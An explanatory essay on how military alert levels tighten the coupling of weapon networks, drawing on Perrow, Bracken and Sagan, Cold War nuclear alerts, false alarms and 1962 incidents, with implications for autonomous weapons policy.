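# How Military Alerts Tighten the Coupling of Weapon Networks, from Nuclear Forces to Autonomous Weapons

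## What are coupling, alert levels and weapon networks?

A military alert is an order that moves armed forces from their peacetime routine to a higher state of readiness. Crews go to their stations, aircraft are loaded with weapons and fuel, staffs open wartime command posts, and some commanders receive permissions they do not normally hold. These steps shorten the time between a decision to fight and the fighting. They can also remove the pauses and checks that keep a false report or a broken part from causing harm elsewhere, a danger that two American scholars, Paul Bracken and Scott Sagan, studied in Cold War nuclear forces. The question matters again because armed forces now buy weapons that can select targets themselves, and commanders can change how these weapons behave through orders and software settings. As far as the public record shows, no large force of such weapons has yet been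 through a full crisis alert, so claims about autonomous forces on alert are projections from evidence that comes mostly from nuclear forces and air defences.

### Perrow's two dimensions

The vocabulary for this danger comes from civilian industry. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought some technologies produce disasters that cannot be explained by the failure of any single part, and he attributed them to a combination of two properties.

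Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Coupling is how quickly and surely a change in one part forces changes in others. According to Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a course review of the book of that name, a system in which everything happens slowly relative to human thinking does not count as tightly coupled. By that measure, ten minutes may be plenty for a crew that understands what is going on but far too little for one that does not.

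Perrow gave a list of marks by which to recognise tight coupling:

- Delays are not possible. The process runs on whether or not anyone is ready for the next step.
- Sequences are fixed. Step B has to follow step A, and nobody can rearrange them to work around a fault.
- There is only one way to reach the goal.
- There is little slack in supplies, equipment or people, so a shortage or a mistake in one place shows up at once in another.
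- Buffers exist only where designers put them in. A buffer is time, distance, spare capacity or a separate step that absorbs a fault before it spreads. In a loosely coupled system people can often improvise one on the spot.

Perrow calls an accident "normal" when it comes from unexpected interactions of failures in a complex, tightly coupled system. He uses the word because the system's structure makes it prone to such accidents, even though they may be rare.

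Three Mile Island was his model case. The accident probably began when about a cup of water leaked from seals in a unit that purified water for the turbine, which set off a false signal and stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had closed two days before blocked their flow, and a repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. The light for that valve responded to the signal sent to the valve rather than its actual position, so the panel indicated that it was closed while coolant poured out for 140 minutes. All four failures happened within the first thirteen seconds. The misleading light and the forgotten valves are examples of interactive complexity, while the speed of the failures is an example of tight coupling, because nobody could have worked out what was happening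 in that time.

A system can be tightly coupled without being complex, and the reverse is also possible. Perrow put dams and universities at opposite corners of his chart. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex. It has few parts, which interact in simple ways, but once the wall fails nobody can delay or divert the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled. A quarrel over one appointment can disturb teaching, research and fundraising in unexpected ways, but this takes months, and in the meantime people postpone meetings, find substitutes and change their minds.

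Coupling and interactive complexity are not fully independent. The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that tightly coupled design itself leads to interactive complexity. This seems right, if incomplete. If a disturbance reaches a distant part in seconds instead of a day, someone who would have caught it on the way no longer does, and two parts that never interacted in practice now do. So a measure that tightens the coupling of a military system may well make the system harder to understand too.

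The same three engineers reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable and that the most dangerous ones should not be built. They think he reached it because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning added backups. They grant that backups can make matters worse. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also loosen the coupling. The engineers argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers split the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. If they are right, how tightly a system is coupled is at least partly a choice.

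Operators in a complex system must be able to act promptly on their own judgement, since no central office can foresee every interaction. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs central control as well, since each operator's action changes the task that the others face. Perrow saw no ready way to satisfy both demands in one organisation, a difficulty that bears on armed forces.

### Alert levels and the DEFCON system

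An alert level is a named step on a scale of readiness. The name is shorthand for an alert posture, which is the set of readiness measures, authorities and settings in force at a given time. A commander sends one word or number, and units he may never speak to carry out the instructions their planners wrote for that level.

Alert levels work only if everyone understands them the same way, but in the 1950s each American command had its own scale. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for the air defence of North America, wrote in its history of late 1959 that having so many scales could have led to "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, approved a uniform system on 25 August 1959, and it took effect on 1 November. It had five Defense Readiness Conditions, or DEFCONs, running from 5 (normal) down to 1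 (war imminent or under way), with a further state called Defense Emergency above them.

NORAD served two governments and could not simply take over an American scale, so at first it kept its own regulation and matched its conditions to the new levels:

| Level | NORAD's matching condition in 1959 | Exercise name |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal readiness | Fade Out |
| DEFCON 4 | Normal readiness, with an increased intelligence watch | Double Take |
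| DEFCON 3 | Increased readiness, conditions 1 and 2 | Round House |
| DEFCON 2 | Increased readiness, conditions 3 and 4 | Fast Pace |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness (air defence readiness) | Cocked Pistol |

The exercise names exist so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real order.

The president and the secretary of defense control the alert level, acting through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of the major commands. For NORAD, which the United States runs jointly with Canada, an agreement that took effect on 2 October 1959 required the military chiefs of both countries to consult their political authorities before raising its readiness in a period of international tension.

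A country's forces need not all be at the same alert level. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces stayed at DEFCON 3. In August 1976, US forces in South Korea went to DEFCON 3 after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom. Two commands that depend on each other can therefore be at different levels, with one operating at close to a wartime tempo while the other still follows its peacetime routine.

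An alert level can change what forces are allowed to do without changing their equipment. In 1959 NORAD's interceptors could carry the MB-1, a nuclear rocket for use against bombers. NORAD wanted authority to scramble aircraft capable of carrying it in Alaska under increased readiness, partly because reaction time there was short. In December the Joint Chiefs agreed that armed interceptors could fly there under those conditions. A new agreement with Canada likewise let American interceptors bring their nuclear weapons into Canadian airspace whenever NORAD's commander declared air defence readiness or a higher condition. Such a declaration removed the need for some other authority to fly with nuclear weapons, a requirement that had been a buffer in Perrow's sense.

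A change of alert level differs from the constant high readiness of some missiles. American land-based intercontinental missiles are always ready to fire within minutes, at DEFCON 5 as much as at DEFCON 2. That readiness makes launch on warning possible, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. Many critics consider this readiness dangerous, and it is certainly tight coupling, but the crews live with it every day. An alert moves bombers, interceptors, ships and command posts from their usual state into one they seldom occupy. Bracken and Sagan were concerned about this transition and the unfamiliar state it leads to.

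### Weapon networks and autonomous weapons

A weapon network consists of sensors, command posts, communications and weapons that act on shared information. A simple one includes a radar, the officer who reads it, the telephone line to the airfield and the interceptor on the runway.

Such a network can have links that its diagram doesn't show. In June 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, wrote to NORAD about bases that his bombers shared with its interceptors, where both forces might need the runway at once. NORAD then found that some bases had written agreements about who took off first, some had verbal ones and some had none, and that the agreements differed over which side had priority. Strategic Air Command's own study found no conflict in the first launch of the bombers on alert. It did not consider possible conflicts later on too serious, because the follow-on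 bombers would take off at longer intervals. Those intervals provided some slack, but the shared runways still linked two forces with different missions and commanders.

The links in newer networks are increasingly software. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The proposal is relevant to coupling because a fault in that software could affect every weapon that depends on it.

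American policy still treats each weapon individually. The governing text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The full definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also includes operator-supervised weapons, where a person watches and can intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

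The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early October 2026, so the 2023 definitions remain the ones to use. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary in June to object to a hurried revision. He listed existing safeguards, including limits on the area in which a weapon may operate and the ability to terminate its use. Both are buffers, since the first provides distance and the second provides a separate step.

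American rules do not require a human to approve each shot, though people outside the field often assume they do. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the directive's phrase "human judgment over the use of force" concerns broader decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. A person can satisfy this requirement by assessing an area and deciding to send the weapon there, and the weapon may then operate by itself. US policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

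The distinction that matters most for coupling is what a weapon does when the human does nothing. In approval mode, the weapon waits for a human to approve the engagement, while in veto mode it fires unless a human stops it in time. Specialists usually describe these as having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop", and they match the directive's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories fairly closely. If the operator is dealing with another alarm, or jamming has cut the radio link, a weapon in approval mode doesn't fire, which may mean missing a target. A weapon in veto mode fires anyway, unless its designers have programmed it to hold fire when it loses contact. Approval mode therefore provides a buffer even when the human fails, while the buffer in veto mode depends on the human paying attention during the countdown.

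Approval for an attack can also become outdated before the weapons arrive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, and whether anyone has really selected those targets.

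The same article describes a weapon that can work in either mode. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator has to make the final decision on each attack. Policy and procedure therefore determine how much of the drone's autonomy is used. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* calls for hardcoding human control instead, presumably because the people who set a policy can also change it.

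American planners already envisage such a shift. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, includes a chapter on the future that describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

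### Coupling can change while the hardware stays the same

Coupling is nearly fixed in a dam, but it can change in an armed force because so much of the force's slack lies in orders, habits and priorities.

Aircraft carriers illustrate how coupling can change while the equipment stays the same. Researchers who studied "high reliability organisations" observed carriers at work and concluded, contrary to Perrow, that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Dulac and colleagues reply that the carriers were not tightly coupled when the researchers were aboard, because it was peacetime. Officers could delay or cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences, and they had many ways to divert an aircraft that could not land. In war, the ship has to meet a schedule that strategic planners set, speed competes with safety, and officers lose much of that freedom.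 Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accident rates in peacetime and during military operations and found none. The claim that carriers have less slack in wartime is well argued, but nobody in this exchange has measured how this affects accident rates.

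## How does going on alert tighten coupling?

If much of a force's slack lies in orders and routines, an order can remove that slack. Bracken, then a professor at Yale, made roughly this argument in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, an essay from the last years of the Cold War.

### The argument

Bracken thought a single fault, such as a flock of geese on a radar screen or a broken computer chip, was very unlikely to start a nuclear war in peacetime. He believed this danger had fallen over the previous twenty-five years because each new layer of warning and intelligence brought new checks and authentication procedures. But he worried about several faults happening at once. Designers can guard against a fault they have thought of, but faults can combine, and people can react to them, in too many ways for any design to cover.

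He then explains that a fault would spread because both superpowers had, over the same period, connected their warning systems closely to the command of their weapons. A reviewer of his earlier book in the New York Review of Books took his word "coupling" to mean the wiring between mechanisms of warning and response, which is narrower than Perrow's sense but consistent with it. An ordinary army can lose one part and save the rest, but a nuclear force may not be able to, because one submarine close to the coast could destroy many of the bombers on the ground or kill the national leadership. So its commanders try to manage every small threat from the centre, with immediate warning and preplanned reactions. A minor disturbance can then set off large movements thousands of miles away.

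In peacetime, institutional checks dampen these overreactions. On a full alert, Bracken wrote, the checks "would be removed, either totally or partially, depending on the level of the alert". He added that this is what going on alert means. Sensors around the world would also flood headquarters with information just as the staff had fewer ways to slow things down. He doubted that the command system would stay stable at the highest alert levels.

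Bracken was forecasting, and his main historical evidence was the summer of 1914, when European armies mobilised by issuing thousands of orders that prompted further orders on the other side. The mobilisations could move Europe towards war but not back, even though nothing malfunctioned in the usual sense.

Sagan reached a related conclusion by applying Perrow's theory directly. His chapter in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, describes large arsenals as complex "by necessity" and tightly coupled "by design, to ensure prompt retaliation under attack". A state that fears losing its weapons to a first strike wants as little delay as possible between warning and response. Because of this tight coupling, according to Sagan's conference abstract *Limits of safety*, when one system fails, others quickly fail too.

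Both men therefore thought nuclear forces were tightly coupled even on an ordinary day. Sagan attributed this to the design of the arsenal. He also warned that American help with weapon safety could backfire if it persuaded new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. Bracken made the more specific claim that an alert tightens the coupling beyond its everyday level, and one can check part of it against the crews' orders.

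### The bombers of Strategic Air Command

Strategic Air Command (SAC) is a useful example because its records are unusually open. By June 1964 it had more than 800 intercontinental missiles, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, bombers still carried most of its striking power.

For many years Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept its forces at DEFCON 4, which involved more intelligence work and tighter security than DEFCON 5. Even at this level, many of its bombers were close to ready for war. *Peace . . . . is our Profession* (1991), SAC's own history of its alert operations, reports that 11% of bombers and tankers were on ground alert in 1957, a third in 1960 and half from July 1961. These aircraft had weapons loaded and crews nearby, and could take off within fifteen minutes. General Power defended the practice as the only way to ensure that some of the force survived a surprise attack.

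The slack was in the other half of the fleet, where aircraft were under repair and crews were training or on leave. An alert has most of its effect there. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to President Kennedy's military representative, General Maxwell Taylor, reports that with one hour's warning the United States could ready nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 weapons. Readying the full force of some 2,300, carrying about 3,400 weapons, took 28 hours, so well over half of the force needed more than an hour, and up to 28 hours, of preparation before launch.

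The National Security Archive's *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* describes a declassified checklist that a wing in Kansas used in September 1964. It lists the command's actions at each DEFCON level. At DEFCON 3, the battle staff assembled at every base and prepared to disperse the aircraft. Flights could go no more than four hours from base, and the command's airborne command post took off. Most of the changes at this level involved the staffs and command posts.

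DEFCON 2 called for the "immediate generation of the SAC force", which meant preparing every bomber and missile for war. Everyone on leave returned, and crews assigned to the first wave had to stay on base. Nearly all other flying stopped so that mechanics could work on the bombers. Officers gave each crew a folder with its route and targets.

American leaders first used the DEFCON system in May 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), and put forces on alert almost routinely in crises during this period. But SAC's move to DEFCON 2 at 10:00 a.m. on 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, is the only time anyone has ordered that level, according to Sherwin's *Gambling with Armageddon* (2020). SAC then readied 1,436 bombers and kept 65 B-52s in the air at any time. So the evidence on what DEFCON 2 does to a bomber force comes from written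 plans and a single month of practice.

Before a bomber that is not on ground alert can attack, someone must recall the crew from home, make the aircraft flyable, load the weapon, hand over the target folder, and then order the take-off and, separately, the attack. At DEFCON 2 the first four of these six steps are already done. None of the four is formally a safety check, but each takes time and involves people who might notice that something is wrong.

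Of these steps, loading the weapon matters most, because it ends the separation between the bomber and its warhead. In October 1962 SAC armed all its bombers, and flights that the command had called "airborne indoctrination training" became a real airborne alert. The Soviet Union seems to have kept this separation for its bombers. Podvig (2025) finds no indication that they ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board. Sagan wanted Russia and the United States to move toward small arsenals, with weapon components kept apart from aircraft and missiles, and civilian organisations in control of the warheads.

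An alert also uses up spare crews and aircraft. In 1961 SAC set a ratio of 1.8 crews to each aircraft. With half the fleet on alert, there are 3.6 crews for each alert aircraft, which leaves room for rest, illness and training. With the whole fleet on alert, there are only 1.8, and on an airborne alert those crews may be flying very long missions. In a 1959 trial, crews flew for 24 hours at a time. During the 1962 alert, mechanics made bombers that were under maintenance just flyable enough for a war mission, so the command used up its reserve aircraft and lowered its usual standard of readiness.

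Alerts greatly reduced the bombers' time and spare capacity but generally did not remove the final approval to attack, so the checklist only partly supports Bracken's argument. SAC launched its bombers under "positive control", which meant that a crew that received the launch message could fly only to a set point and had to circle there until a second message ordered the attack. This let the command save its bombers from a suspected missile attack without committing them to war. The rule still applied at DEFCON 2, and even at DEFCON 1, when crews sat in their aircraft ready to go. A possible exception was a surprise attack, when the National Security Archive believes one message could presumably have sent the bombers straight to their targets. Some messages also dealt with pre-delegation, permission given in advance to use weapons, which would remove an approval.

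Finally, an alert makes more of the force depend on central warning. SAC had cut its take-off time from thirty minutes to fifteen because Soviet missiles would arrive so quickly, but its crews could take off in time only if radar operators and headquarters staff warned them. A false radar report that someone corrects in ten minutes does not affect a bomber that needs a day's work before it can fly, but an armed bomber with its crew beside it can respond. Readying the rest of the fleet therefore protects it from a surprise attack but also exposes it to false alarms.

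### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two false alarms show how the American system behaved when it was not on a crisis alert. On 9 November 1979 an operator's mistake, according to Bracken, sent NORAD's fighter bases a message that the United States was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile and submarine bases across the country automatically went to a higher level of alert.

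Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, heard the story of that night from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, reproduces Gates's account. Brzezinski's military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation and told the assistant to make sure that SAC was launching its planes. The assistant called back to report 2,200 missiles. One minute before he planned to call the president, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Someone had put exercise tapes into the computer by mistake.

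The 1980 alarm began when a 46-cent computer chip failed and the warning computers again reported missiles. SAC crews readied about a hundred B-52s for take-off, other crews prepared the president's emergency aircraft, and the American Pacific commander's airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

In both cases the precautions spread widely before anyone had established whether the attack was real, as one would expect in a tightly coupled system. But the checks worked and nobody fired anything. Bracken reports that NORAD and other commands dealt safely with some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. A defender of the system can fairly count that as a success, but Bracken thought the more important point was that the alarms had shown how strongly the parts depended on each other. Sagan, as the Hudson Institute notes, called the problem of interpreting such events "the catch 22 of close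 calls". In a passage from his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, quoted by the blogger Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he also wrote that the organisations controlling these weapons did better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

The record supports the claim that the checks worked in peacetime, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work in a crisis. In 1980 a false report led crews to prepare about a hundred bombers. At DEFCON 2 the crews would already have done this, so a worried commander's next available precaution would be to launch the bombers. A false alarm could also be harder to dismiss. Brzezinski's assistant could call off the 1979 alarm because the other warning systems showed no sign of an attack, but in a crisis those systems may pick up a great deal of real military activity.

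### What happens when three checks become one

Losing checks could make a headquarters much more likely to mistake a false alarm for a real one. Suppose it puts every alarm through three checks, and each wrongly passes 5% of false alarms as real (an invented figure). If the checks are independent, the probability that a false alarm passes all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If there is time for only one check, the probability is 1 in 20, which is 400 times as high.

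An alert can reduce the number of checks by leaving less time for them, even if nobody cancels any. Suppose there are three checks and each takes three minutes. With nine minutes, the staff can do all three, one after another. With seven minutes, the upper end of Brzezinski's range, they can do two, and with three minutes only one.

The calculation depends heavily on the checks being independent, and an alert could weaken that independence by making everyone more inclined to believe in an attack. If each check passes 20% of false alarms instead of 5%, the three together let through 1 in 125 instead of 1 in 8,000, even though the staff still carry out every step.

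The checks could also share a weakness. Suppose it makes all three miss 1 false alarm in 100, perhaps because they use the same faulty data. If each check still misses 5% of false alarms overall, testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Together, though, they would miss about 1 false alarm in 99 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404³, where 0.0404 is each check's miss rate for the remaining false alarms). Almost all of those misses come from the shared weakness, so adding a fourth or fifth check of the same kind would barely help.

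The last column below assumes 30 false alarms a month, about the rate implied by Bracken's figure of 1,500 in four years. "Getting through" means that an alarm passes every check, whether or not anyone fires.

| Checks | False alarms that get through | Compared with three independent checks | At 30 false alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 5% | 1 in 8,000 | – | One every 22 years |
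| Two of these checks | 1 in 400 | 20 times as many | One every 13 months |
| One of these checks | 1 in 20 | 400 times as many | Three every two months |
| Three checks, each missing 20% | 1 in 125 | 64 times as many | One every four months |
| Three checks with a shared weakness | About 1 in 99 | About 80 times as many | One every three months |

If the checks share a weakness from the start, cutting them from three to one raises the chance of failure only about fivefold, from 1 in 99 to 1 in 20. The alert adds less risk in this case because the peacetime system was already less safe than it looked.

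Backups can do harm, as in the Fermi reactor, and Sagan thought they often did so by creating hidden weaknesses that engineers call common-mode errors. His example was the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar link went dead, SAC could not know whether communications had failed or the Soviet Union had attacked. NORAD therefore installed sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion, and SAC, which wanted its own source, kept a B-52 circling overhead. But the B-52s came from the armed airborne alert, and one that crashed onto the base could have knocked out all three sources of information at once. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons did crash near Thule, and the airborne alert programme ended.

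An alert can also increase the number of alarms that staff have to judge. With the same checks, ten times as many ambiguous events means ten times as many false alarms get through. At that rate, the headquarters in the example would let through about one false alarm every two years with three independent checks, but fifteen a month with a single check. If the example is representative, a headquarters can manage the extra alarms as long as its checks stay independent and staff have time to use them.

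The extra events may also undermine the checks in practice. Bracken gives the example of the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. Moscow had just sent London and Paris a strong warning when the American military headquarters in Europe received a report of unidentified jets over Turkey, where the air force had gone on alert. More reports followed of a hundred Soviet MiG fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that all this might set off NATO's war plan, which at the time meant all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

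The reported jets were actually a flock of swans. The MiGs were an escort, much smaller than reported, bringing Syria's president home from Moscow. A mechanical fault had brought down the bomber, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. An officer who doubted one of these reports would naturally have compared it with the other three, and each of them would have made it look more likely. This check works only if unrelated mistakes rarely happen on the same night. That is usually a safe assumption in peacetime, but a crisis gives people many more things to misread. Bracken expected that on a future alert they would be unable to tell which events were part of the alert.

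## What went wrong during the American nuclear alerts of 1962 and 1973?

American nuclear forces went to the highest alert they have ever reached during the Cuban missile crisis, six years after the false reports of the Suez night. Several things went wrong within a few days, though none set off a nuclear weapon. Sagan reconstructed many of these incidents from formerly secret files in *The Limits of Safety* and asked which of two theories about dangerous organisations they supported.

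### Sagan's test

According to high-reliability theory, an organisation can avoid nearly all serious accidents if it adds backups, learns from its mistakes and trains its people to put safety first. Sagan contrasted this with Perrow's theory, to which he added organisational politics. He explains in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that the people who run a dangerous organisation may want safety, but some of them also want more output, a bigger unit or a promotion. When something goes wrong, they usually find it easier to fire an operator than to change the procedure. Operators know this and keep quiet when they can. The organisation may then learn very little from a near-accident, because the people who could fix the cause never hear of it.

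A high-reliability theorist would therefore expect few serious mistakes during an alert, expect planned safeguards to catch them, and be surprised to see the same mistake twice. Sagan expected failures to combine in strange ways, luck to prevent disasters, and mistakes to recur.

Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory on American nuclear forces because they ought to be a hard place to find evidence for it. *Testing Organisation Man*, Campbell Craig's 2012 article in *International Relations*, sets out the reasons. Avoiding an accident had the highest political priority, and the generals would have suffered from one along with everybody else. The forces' personnel were disciplined, intensively trained and isolated from civilian habits. If normal accidents happen even in these forces, they should happen in more ordinary organisations too.

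Craig also points out that only an accidental nuclear war would directly confirm the pessimistic theory, and that such a war might leave nobody to observe it. Sagan therefore had to work with near-misses, studying the missile crisis, NORAD's warning system and the bomber crash near Thule. Robertson notes in *The Limits of Safety*, a review of Sagan's book, that Sagan also used the 1973 alert to check whether anyone had learned from the earlier mistakes.

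The 1962 alert began with a list of measures that General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, proposed on 22 October to General Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The list, which appears in the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, included putting armed bombers in the air, spreading other bombers and the air defence forces over more bases, moving American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, and bringing SAC to "maximum readiness". Taylor approved the list but delayed the last item until the naval blockade of Cuba took effect, when SAC went to DEFCON 2. The United States then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 3,000 or so, according to Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*. Each of LeMay's measures made sense on its own, but the commands had to carry them all out on top of their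 existing work.

### Peacetime routines that carried on

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was mainly a missile test site. When the alert began, SAC took control of its launch sites. Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists* describes how crews put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten intercontinental missiles there and aimed them at the Soviet Union and its allies. The tenth missile, an Atlas scheduled for a test flight that week, kept its test payload. Its crew launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October.

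Michael Krepon's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes Sagan's account of the launch. Senior officials in Washington were closely following the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and did not know that an American missile had just taken off from California. Krepon wondered whether the base commander had failed to connect the launch with the crisis or had wanted to send Moscow a message. He had no evidence for either and asked his readers for help.

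Soviet intelligence could have learned that Vandenberg now had armed missiles and then mistaken the test launch for the start of an attack. Sagan found that nobody in the responsible organisations had thought this through. Nothing on the American side stopped the test, and the Soviet Union had no early-warning satellite in orbit that could have seen it. The launch would have happened without the alert, but the alert made it dangerous by bringing testing and war readiness, which had been separate activities, together at one base.

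Much the same thing happened with a U-2 spy plane the next day, 27 October. The United States had been sending U-2s to collect radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests since the late 1950s, and nobody thought to cancel these flights during the crisis. One of the pilots strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him and, in Craig's account, held their fire at the last moment as he turned back.

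American fighters also took off, from Alaska, to protect the U-2. They would normally have carried conventional missiles, but according to *The Limits of Safety* they had nuclear ones because of DEFCON 3. NORAD had wanted this sort of arrangement for Alaska in 1959, and it took effect as planned. The planners had been thinking of Soviet bombers heading for American cities, and presumably not of a skirmish over a lost aircraft, in which an American pilot might have found that the missiles he had were nuclear.

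The alert could have turned a fight between a few aircraft into the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945, although it had no part in the pilot's navigation error. There was no fight because the U-2 got out in time. Craig partly credits the caution of the Soviet pilots, which no American safety procedure could have relied on.

Both incidents happened while the leadership's attention was elsewhere. President Kennedy and his advisers supervised the blockade closely because the Navy's standard rules let local commanders use force against a ship that refused a search. But according to a U.S. Institute of Peace publication, Kennedy was "often only dimly aware" of events elsewhere. Even an attentive staff would have found it difficult to keep track of them. Planners can write down what each unit should start doing at a given alert level, but listing everything that should stop is much harder.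 SAC's 1964 checklist did halt other flying, but the purpose was to free up mechanics.

### Improvising to get ready

The other incidents on American bases came from work prompted by the alert. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was installing the first Minuteman missiles. Builders had finished only the first group, or flight, of a planned 15 control centres and 150 launch sites, and the Air Force had accepted these missiles before Boeing technicians had finished testing them. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022), an article by the missile wing's history office, reports that nobody was entirely sure they would work. General Power nevertheless ordered the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. His airmen had to "kluge the system", and the first Minuteman went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on 27 October.

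Sagan writes that officers at Malmstrom rigged the missiles to give themselves "the independent ability to launch missiles immediately", a serious violation of the Minuteman safety rules. He says that when investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone had altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out. Steve Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reported the claim in the *Independent* before Sagan's book appeared.

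The two accounts disagree about who was responsible. In Hallsell's version, Power, the head of SAC, gave the order and the improvisation succeeded. Hallsell does not mention the altered evidence. Another official history, from Malmstrom Air Force Base, also says that SAC ordered the first flight onto alert. Both accounts could be largely true, since Power could have demanded that the missiles be ready without asking which safeguards his men would have to get around. If so, rogue officers were less responsible than a commander who set a deadline his people could meet only by breaking the rules. That explanation would fit Sagan's theory at least as well.

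This is the incident that the alert most clearly caused. It is also the least like a near-miss, because no launch was ever in progress. The officers removed a barrier, and while it was gone, a false report or a reckless officer at Malmstrom would have been more dangerous than usual.

At Volk Field in Wisconsin, by contrast, the pilots came within moments of taking off. LeMay's list had called for spreading out the air defence forces so that a Soviet attack could not catch them all on a few runways. Some F-106 interceptors therefore went to Volk Field, a small Air National Guard base with no control tower, according to War History Online's *The Time A Black Bear Nearly Set Off A Nuclear War*. The interceptors carried nuclear rockets. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* quotes one of the pilots, Dan Barry, who later said that they had never flown with a nuclear weapon on board.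 It adds that the pilots had been told to expect no practice alarms during DEFCON 3.

On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for a person. He had been warned that Soviet saboteurs might come before an attack. The sabotage alarm went to other bases in the region, but at Volk Field a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. The pilots ran to their aircraft and started the engines. In an interview for Racket's *The Duluth, Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, Sagan said that a commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing to stop the aircraft.

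The rule against practice alarms contributed to the problem. In peacetime, a pilot who hears the klaxon runs to his aircraft, but he knows that it is probably a drill and half expects someone to call it off. Commanders had a good reason to end the drills, since they did not want anyone to mistake a real alarm for practice. But this also removed the most common innocent explanation for an alarm, so the pilots concluded that the alarm was real.

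Whether the alert caused the false alarm depends on when the wiring mistake was made. War History Online, a popular site and not the strongest source, blames an engineer who crossed the wires in the rush to open the base. If that is right, the alert caused the fault. In his interview, Sagan mentions only a wiring mistake, which could have been there for years. Either way, the alert made the fault dangerous by putting nuclear weapons on that runway.

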